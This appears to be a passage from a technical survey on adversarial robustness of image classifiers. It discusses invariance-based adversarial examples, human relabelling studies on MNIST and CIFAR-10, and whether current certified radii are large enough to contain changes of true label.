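where the last term is what the ignored values would add for someone who already knew the scores. Ordinary training only raises the first term. Once a few features predict the label well, the network has little reason to use the rest of the evidence, which can stay among the ignored values. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored values, and trained the main network to make that impossible. They prove that if this succeeds completely, the scores keep all the information about the label even on altered inputs. The proof assumes, among other things, that the alteration does not make the ignored values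 informative again.

These attacks put no limit on the size of the change, which makes the definition too broad. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, any ordinary classification mistake would then meet it. If a classifier takes some 3 for an 8, an attacker could "alter" a correctly classified 8 by replacing it with that 3. Tramèr and colleagues therefore require the altered input to stay within a fixed distance of the original, which also makes the idea relevant to certificates.

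### Two kinds of adversarial example

Let f be the classifier, O the oracle and x an input that f labels correctly. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of altered input x* within a distance ε of x:

- x* is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x)
- x* is an invariance-based adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x) but O(x*) ≠ O(x), and the oracle gives x* a real label instead of declaring it unlabelable.

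The first definition assumes that the change preserves the true label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) states this condition explicitly, so a perturbation that changes the true label never counts as adversarial. A certificate of radius ε at x rules out every sensitivity-based example within ε of x. But if an input within that distance has a different true label, the certificate guarantees that the input is an invariance-based example.

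A search for inputs that change the classifier's output but not the true label can miss inputs that change the true label but not the output. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on, but it leaves out 10 of the dimensions when it measures the point's distance from the centre. It is almost perfect on test data. An attacker can move a point around the outer sphere until much of its length lies in the 10 omitted dimensions, and the classifier then places it on the inner sphere. An attacker can also move an inner point outward along those dimensions until it reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier's output stays the same. The first attack works only on outer points and the second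 only on inner points.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that training for robustness in a norm ball cannot prevent both failures. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different label. Norms are not aligned with the oracle for photographs. In one example, covering a goldfinch with a pineapple changes an ImageNet picture by an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same ℓ2 size leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise.

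Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different true label. If the distance measure is misaligned at x, some inputs with the same label as x are at least that far away. Training for a radius below ε* leaves those inputs unprotected, so the classifier may be too sensitive there, while training for a radius above ε* makes the classifier ignore a real change of label. For example, a classifier that is robust at a distance of 19 has to label the pineapple as a goldfinch.

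An aligned distance would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Someone who had such a distance for handwritten digits could take one correctly labelled image of each digit and give any new image the label of the closest of the ten. By the definition of alignment, the closest example always has the right label, so this classifier makes no mistakes. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier can get an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't.

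The argument proves less than the word "tradeoff" suggests. A classifier with a small certificate may still be right about everything outside the ball, as the oracle is, so no classifier has to make either mistake. The proof also concerns a distance that gets every comparison right, but knowing that a certificate is safe requires much less, only a lower bound on ε*. The argument does show that no single radius can define robustness correctly for all inputs.

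### Handwritten digits inside a certified ball

Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits, without using any classifier, to find out whether certified balls contain images with a different true label. For each of 100 test digits, they took training images of other digits and slightly rotated, shifted, stretched and slanted them to match the test digit as closely as possible. They then made two kinds of altered image.

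For the ℓ∞ norm, the researchers moved each pixel of the original towards the matching image, by at most 0.3 or 0.4. For ℓ0, which counts changed pixels, they divided the differences between the two images into connected patches and tried combinations of them. For example, removing two patches of an 8 can leave a 3. They used a generative model to find the combination that looked most like the new digit. The successful ℓ0 examples changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

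Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a label other than the original.

| Digits | Share whose label changed |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% |
| Automated, ℓ0 | 55% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 21% |
| Handmade, ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ up to 0.4 | 37% |
| Handmade, ℓ∞ up to 0.4 | 88% |

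They tested the digits on a classifier for which Huan Zhang and others had proved a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that radius, the classifier returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the evaluators on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade examples, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof was correct, but the classifier made these errors because it kept the original label when the evaluators saw a different digit.

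The 63% and 12% scores depend almost entirely on the images. The evaluators' label had changed on 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones, so any classifier that always returned the original label would get the same scores. The 88% is more informative because it suggests that most MNIST digits are within 0.4 of an image that people would label as a different digit. If that rate holds across the test set, at least 75% of the test digits (87% + 88% − 100%) have both a certificate and such an image inside the certified ball.

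Other defended models also did badly. The next table gives their accuracy under ordinary pixel attacks, scored against the original labels, and how often they agreed with people on automatically generated examples whose label had changed. Binary-ABS is a defence that rounds every pixel to black or white.

| Model | Pixel attack, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.3 | Pixel attack, 0.4 | Agreement with people, 0.4 |
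|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The agreement figures are based on few images, since only 21 of the 100 automated examples at 0.3 met the 70% threshold. The ordinary network was also too invariant, as it failed to assign the new label to about half or more of the changed digits. But the trend held when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against attacks of increasing size. Networks trained at a larger radius matched the human labels less often. A network could also be too invariant at distances where it was not robust. One trained at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under pixel attacks of 0.3, yet it assigned the new label to changed digits at that distance less often than the ordinary network did.

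### Features that are too robust

A classifier can ignore real changes of label and still do well on MNIST's test images because the dataset contains hardly any images like the altered ones. Its digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, and images of different digits are far apart. Some features therefore predict the label in this dataset and also change little under very large perturbations. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps to recognise an 8 in MNIST although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Since most pixels are close to 0 or 1, an attacker who can shift each by 0.4 barely affects the count. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues shows a 1 and a 4 that become identical when every pixel is rounded to black or white.

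Tramèr and colleagues' artificial task, in which the true label is the sign of x₁ and x₂ is the overly robust feature, describes how such features arise. Among all the inputs that the oracle could label, x₂ agrees with the true label with probability

(1 + 1/k) / 2

which is 50.5% for k = 100, hardly better than guessing. People who build datasets tend to discard unusual inputs, and the model represents this by lowering k to 1 + α for some small α. If α = 0.1, x₂ agrees with the true label on 95.5% of the dataset. There are also d weak features, whose averages differ slightly between the two labels, and a small share δ of the dataset's labels is wrong.

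The most accurate classifier for this dataset agrees with the oracle on at least 1 − δ of clean inputs. But it also uses the weak features, so an attacker can defeat it with a shift proportional to 1/√d, which is tiny if d is large. A classifier that returns the sign of x₂ keeps at least 1 − α/2, or 95%, accuracy on the original labels under shifts of 0.99, but it never agrees with the oracle under that attack. A benchmark that scores altered inputs by their original labels would rank the second classifier far above the first.

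In this model, a developer who knows that x₂ and the weak features should not matter can randomize them in the training data, which leaves x₁ as the only useful feature. For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who slightly rotates and shifts a digit before changing its pixels. Differently placed digits come closer to each other in pixel distance, which makes it harder for a network to be constant on large balls around all of them. As expected, high robust accuracy at large radii became harder to reach, and the networks agreed with people more often on the changed digits. Networks trained for large radii still did worse than an ordinary network, so augmentation only reduced the problem.

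Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained networks directly on label-changing examples. They generated 500 examples with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm, had ten people label them, and added them to adversarial training. They then tested the networks on 100 label-changing digits made by hand.

| Training | Clean | Pixel attack, 0.3 | Label-changing digits |
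|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, with label-changing examples | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The combined training recovered more than half of what adversarial training had lost on label-changing digits, but it scored ten points lower against pixel attacks. It did not beat the ordinary network on those digits. Adding the label-changing examples only after adversarial training was worse on both the digits and the pixel attacks. The human labels were essential, because the algorithm's labels were often wrong, and retraining the ordinary network on the algorithm's labels cut its clean accuracy to 7.9%.

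### Robust training on photographs

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness at large radii. On a 784-pixel image, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 11.2. Completely switching 26 pixels, about the average for their successful ℓ0 examples, produces a change with an ℓ2 length of only 5.1. They expected the problem to spread to photographs as defences improved. They noted that some CIFAR-10 defences already aimed for robustness to changes of 32 grey levels, although changes of 25 can reliably mislead people.

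Robust training on photographs seems to reduce excessive invariance far from the original image. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network gave the image a chosen CIFAR-10 label with over 90% confidence. With an ordinary network, the resulting images nearly always looked like noise and varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, whereas real photographs with one label vary substantially in only about 10. Across 18 networks, the images varied in fewer directions when the network was more robust, down to about 250. Only the most robust networks produced any images that a person would recognise, such as horses and dogs.

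*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) found no such benefit. Borji altered CIFAR-10 photographs by an ℓ2 distance of about 16 while keeping the attacked network's answer the same. That network still classified 100% of them correctly, with almost complete confidence, while a second network recognised only 48.5%. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size cut the second network's accuracy to about 15%, so these alterations destroy less of the picture than noise does. In a pilot study, five people also did worse than the attacked network. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success. This result is compatible with that of Salvatore and colleagues, because Borji's adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of only 45%. The images accepted by Salvatore and colleagues' network with 43% were also unrecognisable, and their recognisable images came from networks with 60% or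 more.

Most of these images show nothing recognisable, so an oracle would judge them unlabelable, and they are not invariance-based examples in the bounded sense. They also lie far outside any certified ball. Robust training could well make a network less invariant at such distances and more invariant close to the original, where training penalises changes in the prediction.

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) tried to relax the requirement that a network keep the original label under every allowed perturbation in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. When they attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 16 grey levels, an image of a frog began to look partly like a deer. Standard adversarial training still trains the network to label such an image "frog". Raising its training radius from 8 to 16 grey levels lowered clean accuracy from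 81.1% to 64.9%.

Oracle-aligned adversarial training alternates between two kinds of altered image once the attacks get large. The first kind, made by strong attacks on the network itself, approximates images whose true label has changed. The network is trained to match a blend of its outputs for the clean image and for a more strongly altered one, so its answer may partly change. The second kind is meant to keep the true label, so the method penalizes the attack for increasing a perceptual distance, which compares two images by a network's internal activations instead of their pixels.

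| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | Clean | 8 grey levels | 16 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 85.4% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| Oracle-aligned training | 85.3% | 58.0% | 35.3% |

The last column uses gradient-free attacks because these tend to leave the true label unchanged, so the method improves robustness where robustness is desirable. It is less clear whether the network changes its prediction when the true label changes, because training used the network's own predictions in place of the oracle's and nobody asked people to label the altered images. Addepalli and colleagues also found that it takes a smaller perturbation to change the apparent content of a low-contrast photograph than that of a high-contrast one, which is further evidence against using one radius for all images.

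### People relabelling attacked photographs

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on CIFAR-10. Its best network had 73.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of eight grey levels, the usual radius for this dataset. Addepalli and colleagues had treated changes of this size as imperceptible. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 images on which the attack succeeded. The three people were 25% less accurate on these images than on their unaltered versions.

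Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label or one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. On 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network, because the picture now seemed to show something else. The rest were ambiguous. If people labelled all the remaining attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be about 90%. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

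Even at eight grey levels, roughly 280 of the 10,000 test images have a version that people tend to mislabel in the way the attacker wants. The study is small, and three raters from the research team are not ideal judges of the true label. But the count could also be too low, because nobody examined the 7,371 images on which the network withstood the attack. Some of those may have versions whose true label changes while the network's answer stays the same, which would be true invariance-based examples. In the roughly 280 cases, the network changed its answer along with the people, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A network certified on the same ball would have had to keep the old label.

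### Are today's certified radii large enough?

For photographs, most current certificates use the ℓ2 norm, and their radii are much smaller. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by eight grey levels produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74. The largest radius at which Hu and colleagues report results for that dataset is 0.42, about a quarter of that length. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) shows a CIFAR-10 picture that is still clearly a horse after an adversarial perturbation of length 1.2.

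For ImageNet, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured how far an image has to be perturbed before people change their answer. They used adversarially trained networks to design the perturbations and showed the perturbed images for a fifth of a second to online participants, who chose among nine categories such as "dog", "bird" and "crab". These perturbations had a large effect on people's answers, while those designed with an ordinary network had almost none. The table compares the distances they measured with the certified radii for images of the same size.

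| ℓ2 distance | What happens at this distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | Radius of Hu and colleagues' largest ImageNet certificates |
| 3 | Largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' smoothing results |
| 9 | People start to choose the attacker's target category more than 10% of the time |
| 19 | A pineapple can replace a goldfinch |
| 30 | About 90% of answers differ from the original category, and a targeted attack succeeds about 60% of the time |
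| 130 | Typical distance between two unrelated photographs |

The gap between 1 or 3 and 9 suggests that current ImageNet certificates rarely cover a change of true label. To erase an object of 50 × 50 pixels within an ℓ2 distance of 1, an attacker could change each of its 7,500 colour values by only about three grey levels, so the object would have to be almost invisible to begin with. The objection of Tramèr and colleagues is therefore decisive for MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, but it hardly applies to the ℓ2 certificates now available for photographs.

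The margin is smaller than it looks in the table. Gaziv and colleagues found the distances with imperfect models of human vision, so a better search might change people's answers with smaller perturbations. Their nine categories are also broad. Smaller perturbations may be enough to alter the details that distinguish two similar dog breeds, and a label that depends on a single small object, such as a distant traffic light, could change within a much smaller ball. Certificates that do not use a norm ball can cover inputs whose true label has changed, however small the norm-ball radii are. For example, a rotation certificate can cover a 6 turned upside down, which becomes a 9.
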